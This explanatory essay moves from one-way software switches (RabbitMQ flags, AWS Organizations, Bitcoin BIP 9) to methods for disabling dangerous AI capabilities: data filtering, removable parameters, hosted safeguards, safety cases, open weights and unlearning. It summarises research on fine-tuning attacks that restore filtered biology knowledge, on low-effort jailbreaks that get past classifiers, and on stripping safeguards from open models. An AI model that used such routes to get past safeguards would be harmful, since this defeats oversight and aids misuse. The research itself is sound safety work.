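Administrators often install software from an image, a ready-made package they can use to start any number of identical copies. In *New feature flag prevents upgrade when using official Docker image* (Jordan, 2021), a RabbitMQ user reported that a node from the newer official image couldn't join a cluster that still ran the older version, because the node started with a new flag already enabled. Diana Parra Corbacho replied that setting an environment variable to an empty value makes a new node start with all flags disabled.

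That problem was easy to notice because the node failed to join. Suppose instead that someone enables a risky capability on one computer, makes an image of it and installs that on 500 machines. All 500 start with the capability enabled, and the people who receive them may not know there was a choice.

Whether a copy inherits the decision depends on where the switch is. The fuse in a Raspberry Pi is part of the chip, so copying the memory card to another board doesn't copy the fuse's setting. A setting stored in software is copied with the image. An administrator can therefore go back by starting a fresh copy from an image made before the decision, when the capability was still disabled, although any data created since that image was made has to be handled separately.

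#### Commands that change their meaning

An old instruction can also come to have a new effect. RabbitMQ has a command that enables all stable flags at once, and its developers recommend running it after every successful upgrade. In version 4.1, this command left out `khepri_db`, the flag that moves a cluster to the Khepri database. Administrators had to enable it by name, and RabbitMQ's *How to Enable Khepri* advised them to test Khepri thoroughly first, because it lacked the older database's 17 years of extensive use.

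With version 4.2, the developers considered Khepri mature and reclassified the flag as stable. RabbitMQ announced that the same command now enables it too. An administrator who wrote a script around this command years earlier and hasn't read the announcement will migrate the cluster's database without having decided to. Listing the approved flags by name in the script prevents this, but someone must then update the list with each version.

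#### One default for ten thousand installations

A supplier that enables a feature by default makes one judgement for all its customers. Suppose there are 10,000 installations, and the supplier and every administrator each have a 5% chance of wrongly enabling a harmful feature. On average, 500 installations are affected whoever decides. If the administrators decide independently, the number will be close to 500, but if the supplier decides, it will be either none or all 10,000.

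Suppliers can reasonably argue that they know more than most administrators, because they wrote the feature and hear about failures from many customers. If this reduces their chance of error to 1%, the average number of mistakes falls from 500 to 100. But there is then a 1% chance that every installation is wrong at once, and the supplier can't fix a one-way feature by sending out a new default. The supplier could avoid that risk and keep much of the advantage by first changing the default for a few hundred new installations.

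### Asking everyone first

An obvious remedy for a decision that affects many people is to ask them. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, does this for one of its one-way switches, in AWS Organizations, a service that lets a company manage many AWS accounts together. An organisation can use the service only to combine bills, or it can enable "all features", which lets a central management account impose policies on the others. AWS states that an organisation cannot return to combined billing alone after enabling all features.

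The management account may have created some of the member accounts itself and invited others that already existed. Every invited account has to approve the change. AWS's *Standard migration process to enable all features with Organizations* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The administrator of the management account starts the process and confirms that the organisation can't go back.
2. AWS sends a request to each invited account.
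3. The accounts have 90 days to accept. If any of them hasn't accepted by then, all the requests expire and the process has to start again.
4. Once every invited account has accepted, the administrator of the management account completes the change and confirms it once more.

The request matters because an account gives up much of its control. AWS warns that the new policies can restrict even the account's own administrator and might prevent the account from leaving the organisation. An unwilling member should therefore leave before the change.

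Refusing gives an account limited protection, because the management account can then remove it from the organisation or send the request again. Repeated requests make acceptance more likely, because one acceptance is enough however many times the account has declined. If each request had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one acceptance in five requests would be 83%. Real answers are less independent, since an administrator with a firm objection will probably keep declining, but an undecided or busy one may eventually click "Accept".

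AWS holds that accounts created inside the organisation don't need to approve the additional control, so it doesn't ask them. This makes sense if the management account's owner also runs those accounts. But a large company may have created accounts for departments that have worked independently for years, and those departments have no say. A new organisation has all features enabled by default, so there is nothing to approve. Accounts that are invited later learn from the invitation that all features are enabled, and can decline to join.

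Bostrom and colleagues raise the same question about who should count. They suggest a vote among everyone who can take the step, mainly because such people are often easy to identify. But they note that three people may then be deciding for millions, and that those who thought the step a bad idea may never have acquired the means to take it, which leaves enthusiasts with most of the votes. An organisation that gives a vote only to administrators who asked for the relevant permission would have the same bias towards enthusiasts.

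### When one refusal is enough

Requiring everyone's approval prevents one person from mistakenly enabling a harmful capability alone, but it also lets one person mistakenly block a useful one. Suppose the capability is sound, and each of 20 switch holders independently has a 95% chance of recognising this and approving it. All 20 will approve only 36% of the time, so there is a 64% chance that at least one mistaken refusal keeps the capability from everyone.

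Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and call the person who blocks the step a "spoiler". Their examples include the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. In the AWS procedure, an account's administrator can block the step either by objecting or by overlooking the request for 90 days.

For a one-way switch, the two mistakes aren't equally serious. If the group wrongly leaves a capability disabled, it can vote again next year. If it wrongly enables the capability, there is no second vote. This is a reason to demand more than a bare minimum of support, but not necessarily everyone's. The table compares several rules for 20 people whose judgements are independent and 95% reliable:

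| Rule | Group enables a harmful capability | Group enables a sound capability |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person can enable it | 64% | Almost 100% |
| Any two people together | 26% | Almost 100% |
| One designated person decides | 5% | 95% |
| 11 of 20 must approve | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |
| 18 of 20 must approve | Almost 0% | 92% |
| 19 of 20 must approve | Almost 0% | 74% |
| All 20 must approve | Almost 0% | 36% |

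A bare majority works very well here, and requiring 20 votes instead of 18 does a great deal of harm without a noticeable gain in safety. Majority voting also works when people's judgement is much poorer. If each person is right only 70% of the time, a group that requires 11 votes out of 20 enables a harmful capability in about 2% of cases and a sound one in 95%. If the vote had to be unanimous, the group would almost never enable anything.

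The rule that any two people can act together is surprisingly weak, because an enthusiast can ask 19 colleagues for a second signature and needs only one to agree. Sending every proposal to the same reviewer outside the group would be safer. If this reviewer is also 95% reliable and judges independently, the risk is 0.64 × 0.05, or about 3%, and a sound capability still gets through 95% of the time.

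All these figures assume that people judge independently. If the 20 people rely on the same mistaken report, they will all vote the same way, and counting the votes adds nothing. Bostrom and colleagues expect a majority vote to reduce bias only if people's biases are at least partly independent. An organisation may therefore gain more from three reviewers who test the capability in different ways than from 20 who read the same summary.

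### Counting to a threshold: Bitcoin

The digital currency Bitcoin has used a threshold rule for permanent changes. It has no administrator who could enable them. Computers around the world check transactions, and participants called miners collect them into blocks, which form a chain. Everyone has to apply compatible rules, or the chain may split.

Wuille, Todd and colleagues (2015), in *BIP 9*, specify how the network can adopt a type of rule change called a soft fork, which older software can tolerate. Miners show their support by setting a particular bit in the blocks they produce. The software counts these bits over periods of 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks. In the arrow notation, leaving out a few technical details, a proposal moves through these states:

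- defined → {defined, started, failed}
- started → {started, locked in, failed}
- locked in → {active}
- active → {active}
- failed → {failed}

A proposal becomes locked in if at least 1,916 of the 2,016 blocks in a period (95%) carry the bit. It becomes active one period later and stays active. It fails if it hasn't reached the threshold by its deadline, which Wuille and colleagues recommend setting a year after the start.

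A soft fork often makes previously valid transactions invalid, so its effect can be closer to a restricting lock than to one-way enablement, but the procedure would suit either. Its most useful feature for a one-way switch is that "failed" is as final as "active". An ordinary one-way switch stays available until somebody uses it, and AWS can repeat a request without limit. Under BIP 9, supporters of a failed change have to make a new proposal, which everyone can see. Wuille and colleagues included the deadline to free the bit for another proposal. An earlier method had no way to reject a change permanently, and an unfinished change blocked all later ones.

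The deadline limits the number of attempts, but a year still has about 26 counting periods, and the proposal needs to reach the threshold in only one. Suppose each block independently has a 94% chance of carrying the bit, slightly below the required share. The proposal then has about a 3% chance of reaching the threshold in any one period, but about a 50% chance over the year. At 93%, the chance over the year is only about 0.3%, so repetition matters only when support is very close to the threshold.

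#### What the miners' votes mean

Bitcoin Core's *version bits miners faq* (2016), from the project that maintains the most widely used Bitcoin software, describes the bit as a signal that a miner can validate the new rules. On this reading, the bit resembles RabbitMQ's check that every node supports a flag, since it shows whether the machines are ready, not whether the change is a good idea. Signals are also counted by block, so miners with more computing power have more influence, and people who only own or spend bitcoins have none.

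A miner who is ready for a change can still withhold the signal, and with a 95% threshold, miners who produce slightly more than 5% of the blocks can stop it. This led to a dispute over a change called SegWit. According to Mapping Bitcoin's *version bits*, many people objected that BIP 9 gave miners a veto. Some users put economic pressure on the miners by threatening to reject any blocks that didn't signal support.

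Developers have tried two ways of limiting such a veto. The first is an optional setting, described in bips.dev's *BIP 8*, that moves a proposal about to run out of time into a final "must signal" period instead of letting it fail. This takes power from a blocking minority, but the people who choose the setting have largely decided the result in advance. The second is to lower the threshold. The required share for the Taproot change in 2021 was 90%, as *BIP 9 (VersionBits)* records, and the proposal would have failed if miners hadn't signalled between April and August.

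People without a vote should at least get a warning. Once a proposal is locked in, software that doesn't recognise the change is supposed to alert its user that new rules are coming, and more insistently once they apply. The locked-in period gives that user about two weeks to upgrade, but nobody can cancel the change during it. For a risky capability, a designer could allow a proposal to move from "locked in" to "failed" if someone discovers a serious fault in those two weeks.

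## Can a risky AI capability be shipped disabled?

In ordinary software, a developer can point to the code that a switch controls. A language model has no such code for virology or hacking. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, to make the model better at predicting text from a vast collection of documents. All of the model's abilities come from these numbers together, so a developer who wants to ship a model with one ability disabled has to decide where to block it.

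| Where the block is | What is missing | Who can enable the ability | What keeps it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Most of the knowledge | Anyone who can retrain the model and has suitable text | The cost of the text and the retraining |
| Removable parameters | The part of the model that contains much of the knowledge | Whoever has the missing part, or anyone who can retrain the rest | Custody of that part, and the cost of retraining |
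| Safeguards around a hosted model | Permission | The provider | Filters, and the provider's control of the weights |
| Instructions | A request that the rules allow | Businesses and users, within the developer's limits | The model's training to follow the rules |

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and customers reach it over a network without ever having the weights.

### Leaving the knowledge out

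Data filtering removes text about a dangerous subject before training starts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They filtered out text related to biological threats in three steps:

1. A language model drew up a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on the subject.
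2. A simple search approved every document with fewer than two of these terms. About 92% of the documents passed.
3. A small classifier, a program trained to sort text, assessed the rest and discarded those it rated as unsafe.

The whole procedure added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded everything the search had flagged.

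They measured the result with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on this test, compared with 25% for guessing, so they added a version in which the model never sees the answers side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores in unrelated subjects didn't drop.

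The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back through fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model. They used up to 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, which took about 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models went through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning and resisted it far better than models with safeguards added after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps.

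This is a lower limit on the effort needed to enable the ability. The fine-tuning text was only about 0.06% the size of the original training text, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good text to be harder to get than computing power. The research dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to create.

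Teaching the filtered models falsehoods added little protection. The researchers had another AI model rewrite the biology documents with errors and mixed the altered versions into the training data. This often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because the models still learned enough vocabulary from the false documents to guess well.

#### Filtering words instead of documents

A harmless document can contain a few dangerous sentences, so a filter that works on whole documents has to either discard harmless text or let some dangerous sentences through. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while preserving biology. In one version, the model could still read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other,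 they replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. When its training data was filtered by token, with placeholders replacing the removed tokens, it predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. On two sets of medical exam questions, the models trained on filtered data scored around chance.

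The factor of 7,000 describes how little medicine the model learned, not how much retraining would restore it. Rathi and Radford report that filtering was ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading method of unlearning, which suppresses knowledge in a finished model. Both forms of filtering also worked better in larger models, which is encouraging, but the largest model they tested was small by current standards.

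#### Results from biology models

Some AI models learn from genetic sequences or proteins instead of ordinary text. When training Evo 2 on genomes, its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning on the excluded genomes can improve some of the model's potentially dangerous abilities. But nobody knows how good Evo 2 would have been without the filter, so it is hard to tell how much of the lost ability came back. The study therefore trains protein models with different amounts of filtering and measures how hard it is to recover the lost ability in each.

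The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a filtered biology model on data from 110 viruses that infect humans. The model gained a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity. The review concludes that filtering alone is not enough to prevent harmful fine-tuning.

Measured resistance to fine-tuning also depends on how well the attacker fine-tunes the model. *DETER* (2026) cites research in which better fine-tuning settings greatly reduced the resistance found in earlier tests. Its own method trains with text that would otherwise be left out, in a way that makes the model harder to fine-tune on that subject.

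#### Knowledge that arrives later

A filtered model can still use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each hard to answer without a particular scientific abstract and easy with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. A model that can search the web may therefore regain some of the ability without retraining.

They argue that this gives a malicious user limited help, since a person who can find the document could read it themselves. That is convincing for a single fact in a single abstract, but less so if the difficult part is combining fifty papers into a plan, which their questions did not test.

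Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard applied after training that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous subjects, stopped the models from using the abstracts. But no combination of defences held up when an attacker fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstract with the questions.

### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

With data filtering, a developer who wants versions with and without the ability has to train two models. It would be cheaper to train one model and keep the dangerous knowledge in a removable part. Similarly, encrypted data in ZFS stays inside datasets that administrators can destroy, while traces of `embedded_data` can be anywhere in the pool. The knowledge in an ordinary language model is more like `embedded_data`.

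Training software works out after each prediction how it should adjust each parameter. Gradient routing, a method from 2024, blocks some of these adjustments depending on the subject of the text, so that knowledge of one subject collects in a reserved set of parameters. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called selective gradient masking, which treats three kinds of text differently:

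- **Text labelled dangerous:** the whole model makes the prediction, but the software adjusts only the reserved parameters.
- **Text labelled safe:** the software sets the reserved parameters to zero first, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- **Unlabelled text:** the whole model trains normally.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which removes whatever knowledge they contain.

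Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. They then fine-tuned it on data that was half biology until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model.

| Method | Biology text needed to restore the ability |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
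| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

The original training text contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology, and restoring the ability took about two-thirds as many, which suggests that the knowledge was largely gone. The method also made general training about 5% to 6% less efficient.

The method also tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does. In another experiment, the researchers removed Spanish from a small bilingual model but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The rest of the model learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled text. Once the reserved parameters had learned Spanish from labelled examples, training on the unlabelled Spanish mostly adjusted those parameters too.

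#### Modules with their own switches

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of a model. In simplified form, a layer with four modules computes:

output = core(*x*) + *m*₁ × module₁(*x*) + … + *m*₄ × module₄(*x*)

Each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. This is very close to an ordinary software switch. Four modules allow 16 (2⁴) combinations of abilities from one training run, and whoever runs the model can change the combination at any time.

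The researchers tested an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Removing a module had about the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. Training a separate filtered model for each of the five combinations they compared would have taken five times as much compute. The method still closely matched filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

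In their setup, training on virology text always adjusts the virology module, and half the time it also adjusts the core. Adjusting the core makes the model better at virology when the module is on, but also leaves it with more of that ability when the module is off.

The retraining test was mild, using only about half a million tokens per subject. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the ability, as with filtered models. They also don't know whether later stages of training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would strengthen or weaken the separation.

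#### Adding a removable part to an existing model

These methods have to be used from the start of training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with finished mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called "experts", and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

The researchers copy the experts that activate more often on dangerous text than on ordinary text. They then continue training so that dangerous text adjusts only the copies and ordinary text adjusts only the originals. Finally, they remove the copies and apply an unlearning method to clean up what remains. The developer can keep the copies for authorised users and give everyone else the model without them.

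The results for one model, Qwen3.5, show how much depends on who does the later training. These are its scores on a multiple-choice test of biology related to weapons, where guessing gives 25%:

| Version of the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% |
| Copies removed, before the clean-up | 62.9% |
| Copies removed, after the clean-up | 32.4% |
| Copies put back after the clean-up | 80.8% |
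| Developer fine-tunes with the copies in place, then removes them | 42.8% |
| Somebody fine-tunes after the copies are gone | 63.0% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the 42.8%, which is a good result for a developer who wants to keep improving a model before releasing it. But a customer who downloads the public version doesn't have the copies, so the 63.0% is the relevant figure after release. The public version has regained about two-thirds of the original's advantage over guessing.

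This happened without an attack, after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions from which the life-science material had been removed. Training the model on biology would presumably recover more. Removing the copies still worked better than unlearning alone, since the best model treated with unlearning alone returned to 78.3%.

Before the clean-up, removing the dedicated part had taken away only about a third of the original model's advantage over guessing, so much of the knowledge was still elsewhere in the model. A developer therefore can't assume that removing the part built to contain an ability has removed the ability.

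### Blocking access to a hosted model

A provider that keeps the weights on its own servers can leave the risky capability in the model and control who uses it. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and run classifiers that check customers' requests and the model's answers. It can relax these safeguards for customers it trusts, so two customers may get different answers from the same weights.

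The provider controls the switch in this arrangement. Before granting access, it can check a customer's identity, employer and reason for asking. The switch is reversible because the provider can also revoke access, starting with the customer's next request. Revoking access doesn't take back answers the customer has already received.

Vetting reduces misuse but also excludes some honest people. Suppose 10,000 people apply, ten of whom want to do harm, and the provider's checks catch 90% of the harmful applicants but wrongly reject 5% of the honest ones. One harmful applicant gets access, and about 500 honest applicants don't. If the harmful applicant sends 200 requests a day and the provider takes three days to notice, they will have sent 600 requests before the provider revokes their access.

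A provider may approve a laboratory as an organisation, and the laboratory may then give 300 employees access to the account. As with the Windows setting for AI agents, one administrator's decision then applies to people whom nobody asked or checked.

The main weakness is that the model already has the ability, so an attacker only has to get past the safeguards. Rathi and Radford note that people have found low-effort "jailbreaks", prompts that make a model answer despite its safeguards, even for models protected by classifiers. Using a stolen account with relaxed safeguards would be easier still.

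Providers can combine restricted access with a model that lacks the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a database of sensitive information only when it is working for trusted users. A filtered model can still use information it reads, which is normally a weakness of filtering, but here it lets the provider turn the capability on and off. If the provider closes the database to a customer, the model no longer has the information when working for that customer, and a jailbreak alone can't bring it back. The modules Roland and colleagues propose would work similarly, with the provider turning on the virology module only for approved laboratories.

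Both designs depend on the provider keeping control of the missing part. If the provider gives a customer the database or the module to run themselves, it can no longer revoke access, and enabling the capability becomes one-way.

### Instructions that widen or narrow the defaults

Some abilities are off only because the model follows a rule about when to use them. A business that builds a product on a model, often called an operator, can write standing instructions for the model, and the product's users can add their own. One operator might forbid all discussion of drugs in a children's homework service, while another might ask for exact doses in a service for doctors.

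AI developers publish rules about who may change a model's behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own rules above instructions from businesses building on the model, and ranks those above users' requests. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lets operators widen or narrow the defaults and decide how far their users may do so. Under it, Claude should apply more scrutiny to requests that unlock a behaviour than to requests to be more careful.

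Considering many people who send the same message shows why the two kinds of request should be treated differently. Suppose 1,000 users say they are nurses and ask for details about overdoses, and ten of them are lying. The model can't tell them apart, so in effect it has to choose one policy for all of them. If each answer to an honest user does 1 unit of good and each answer to a liar does 200 units of harm, the total value of answering is 990 − 2,000 = −1,010, and the model should refuse.

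In general, if *q* is the share of people who are lying, *b* the benefit of answering an honest one and *h* the harm from answering a liar, the model should unlock the behaviour only when:

*q* < *b* / (*b* + *h*)

For the overdose question, the limit is 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. For a request to use swear words, *h* might be only 2, and the model could agree even if almost a third of the people asking were lying about their age. When somebody asks the model to be more careful, a lie usually does very little harm, so the model can agree without checking.

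Restrictions can be harmful, however. An operator could instruct a model to hide a product's dangers from customers, or to give no advice in an emergency. The formula covers these cases too, because *h* is large even though the request narrows what the model does.

Vetting helps by lowering *q*. If a provider checks people's professional registration and only one in 1,000 of the remaining users is lying, answering the overdose question is worth 999 − 200 = 799. It can then be reasonable for the model to grant a request that it should refuse from an anonymous user.

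Instructing a model not to use an ability is the weakest way to disable it. The model still has the ability, and a request to enable it arrives in the same form as any other message. An instruction is also the easiest method to reverse, since it usually lasts only as long as the conversation or product that contains it.

### Where the comparison with a switch fails

Switching off a capability requires a clear boundary around it. For a learned capability, whoever labels the text sets that boundary, which may include knowledge that people want to keep. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier that O'Brien and colleagues used finds 98% of the hazardous biology, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous, so more than half of the text such a filter discards is harmless.

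Related abilities get worse even if the labels are good. After Jin and colleagues removed knowledge related to biological weapons from Intern-S2, the model scored 68.2% on ten ordinary biology and health subjects, compared with 85.8% for a version that had gone through only the unlearning step. The two versions scored almost the same in other subjects. A hospital might therefore find the safer version noticeably worse at its everyday work, even though the average score over all subjects hardly changed. Roland and colleagues accept that no method may be able to separate two abilities that overlap heavily.

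A capability can also be only partly switched off. In an experiment with children's stories, Roland and colleagues removed a category called "A Deadline or Time Limit" from a small model. It still predicted those stories as well as an ordinary model that had completed 61% of its training, because most of what a small model needs for any story is general English, which it had learned from the other categories. The gap between the altered and ordinary models grew with model size, as more of the skill is specific to the subject in larger models, but even those kept some of the ability.

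O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, such as scientific facts that appear in only a few documents. It seems to work less well for tendencies, such as writing insults, which need no special knowledge. Other researchers have found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke. But when Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions, the filtered models learned to do so better than an unfiltered one, so a model evidently doesn't have to know medicine to recognise a medical question.

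### What a developer must show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Several British industries already use them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to advanced AI and distinguishes several kinds of argument. Three of them correspond roughly to the ways of disabling an ability described here.

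| Argument | Where it fits | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Filtered data or removed parameters | The system can't cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without restrictions |
| Control | Safeguards around a hosted model | Neither users nor the system can get round the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | Instructions | The system could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended |

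"The capability is off" could mean any of these, and evidence for one doesn't establish another. For example, a provider whose filters block every dangerous request in a test has evidence of control, but not of what would happen if somebody stole the weights.

Inability is the most demanding claim a developer can make about a model as it stands. A red team, which plays the attacker, must first work out how the model could contribute to a catastrophe, then design test tasks the model would have to complete to do so. The model must fail these tasks even after fine-tuning on them, and the developer must show that the fine-tuning was good enough to bring out any hidden ability. The model must also remain incapable for as long as it is in use, and the red team must be roughly as inventive as real attackers.

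None of the experiments on filtering or removable parts meets this standard, and most of the researchers don't claim that theirs do. O'Brien and colleagues stress that their attacks show only the minimum an attacker could achieve. Their questions test factual knowledge, while a real attack may also require laboratory skill or other tools. Jin and colleagues measured recovery after ordinary fine-tuning, which shows what a careless customer might restore but not what a determined one could. Shilov and colleagues used small models, which are too weak for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities, so they measured how well the models predict text about biology instead.

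These experiments can support a narrower claim with a stated limit. A developer could say, for example, that a model without access to outside documents stays near chance on a certain test after a competent team fine-tunes it on 300 million tokens. Other switches have similar limits, such as "until restart" or "for the life of this chip". A buyer can then judge whether likely attackers have more text or computing power than that, and whether the product will have web access.

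Control and trustworthiness are difficult to establish because tests cover much less than real use does. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards. A team that tries 1,000 independent prompts has about a 10% chance of finding one that works. If users send 100,000 such prompts, at least one will almost certainly succeed. Clymer and colleagues discuss the same difficulty, including the case where users together put more effort into finding jailbreaks than the evaluators did.

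The argument can also become outdated. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers discover a model's abilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand. A provider may also update a hosted model without telling the businesses that build on it, so a test that found an ability to be off in March may not apply to the model in use in June.

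Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking a safety case and withdraw their certification if new evidence undermines it. The provider of a hosted model can respond by closing access the same day. But if a capability can't be disabled once enabled, it stays on even after auditors withdraw certification. Before shipping such a switch, a developer would need two safety cases, one for the model with the capability off and one for the model with it on.

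## Can an AI capability be switched off once people use it?

An AI developer can create a one-way switch without meaning to. Once it publishes a model's weights, nobody can get the copies back. If it keeps the weights on its own servers, it can withdraw the model at any time, but customers may rely on the model so heavily that withdrawing it would do a lot of damage. People call both situations irreversible, although the developer is unable to switch the model off only in the first.

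### Published weights

A model's weights are files, and anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own hardware without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot switch those copies off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, concludes that nobody can roll back all existing copies of a published model. Hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can still get it from someone who stored a copy or uploaded it elsewhere.

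Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases "one-directional", because a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. In the arrow notation:

- hosted → {hosted, withdrawn, published}
- withdrawn → {withdrawn, hosted, published}
- published → {published}

The French company Mistral made the first of these moves with its model Mistral Large 4 in October 2026. It offered the model as a hosted preview on 6 October and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the weights have been available on Hugging Face since 29 October, 23 days after the preview began. t3n's *Souveränes ChatGPT?* (2026) also describes a three-week preview.

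During those 23 days, Mistral could learn from real use of the preview while it was still able to close it and cut off every user at once. But it had already promised a release date, so cancelling would have broken a public commitment. Ordinary use of a hosted model also doesn't show what people can do with the weights once they can retrain them. Developers have to test that themselves before release. OpenAI did so for its gpt-oss models by fine-tuning them as an attacker would, and reported that the resulting versions did not reach its threshold for high capability.

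Mistral says its model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests related to cyberattacks, the highest rate measured among open models. If every attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 times would have a 50% chance of at least one success. On a hosted service, the company could notice the attempts and close the account. Once the weights are public, the attempts happen on computers Mistral can't see, and the user can retrain the model to stop refusing. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* counts thousands of versions of advanced open models on Hugging Face whose safeguards somebody has deliberately removed. Mistral concedes that Large 4 could make real attacks easier.

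Two restraints remain after publication: the licence and the cost of running the model. Anyone who wants to offer the model as a service must buy a separate commercial licence from Mistral. This requirement deters companies that Mistral could sue, but does little to deter criminals. The model is also expensive to run, since it has about a trillion parameters, and all the examples in Mistral's documentation use eight graphics processors. Because of this expense, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. The cost is likely to fall as hardware gets cheaper, while the published copies stay the same. Mistral already offers a compressed version for newer Nvidia chips.

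### Can a model unlearn an ability after release?

Unlearning suppresses knowledge in a finished model. A developer whose model is already in use might hope to switch off a dangerous ability by unlearning it and publishing the new version.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests a switched-off capability usually comes back when someone retrains the model. Unlearning was the easiest to undo of the methods Shilov and colleagues compared, and Jin and colleagues reversed most of its effect just by fine-tuning a model on general instructions.

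Both groups were comparing unlearning with their own methods, so they had some interest in it doing poorly. But broader reviews are also cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people can disable safeguards by retraining a model on harmful examples, and that it is still hard to measure how well safeguards hold up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says researchers still need to develop methods that reliably make models unlearn dangerous abilities.

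Even perfect unlearning would only produce a new set of files. The old copies would remain unchanged, and nobody could force their owners to replace them. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model and ten of them intend to misuse it. If the other 9,990 install the new version, the developer can report that 99.9% of users have updated, but the danger is the same because the ten still have the old version.

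Such an update might even make matters worse. Tse and colleagues say one benefit of open weights is that defenders can run and adapt a model on their own systems to look for vulnerabilities. If an update removes the model's hacking skills, defenders who install it lose a tool that attackers still have.

Updates work better for faults that hurt the model's own users, because those users want the fix. Even then, the fix spreads slowly, because many developers may build products on the same open model, and each developer has to notice, test and install the new version. A provider of a hosted model can replace the files on its own servers, which gives every customer the fix.

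### Going after the hardware

A government that can't recall a model could still try to control the computers that run it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists what governments would need for a coordinated halt. Most of the plans it examines rely on controlling AI chips, by tracking shipments, inspecting data centres or building in mechanisms that restrict what the chips can do.

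They also rate how ready each measure is, and find no technological hurdle to limiting the release of dangerous models or giving access only to selected users. There are no working prototypes yet of models that run only on particular hardware, or of models that nobody can fine-tune for dangerous purposes. The measures that are ready therefore have to be taken before publication, while most of those that might limit the damage afterwards are still ideas.

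Acting late also affects more people. Barnett and colleagues hope that a monitoring system could exempt consumer computers, unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread. In that case, being unable to switch off one model could lead to restrictions on everyone who owns a powerful computer. They add that it may be impossible to control dangerous AI after its release.

### Withdrawing a hosted model: Claude Fable 5

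In June 2026 the US government made the AI company Anthropic withdraw a model three days after launching it. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners working on cyber defence.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
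| 12 June | The government orders Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals; Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to customers |

The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) counts 18 days from the suspension to the end of the controls. Some reports give 19 days because customers had to wait until the following day for access.

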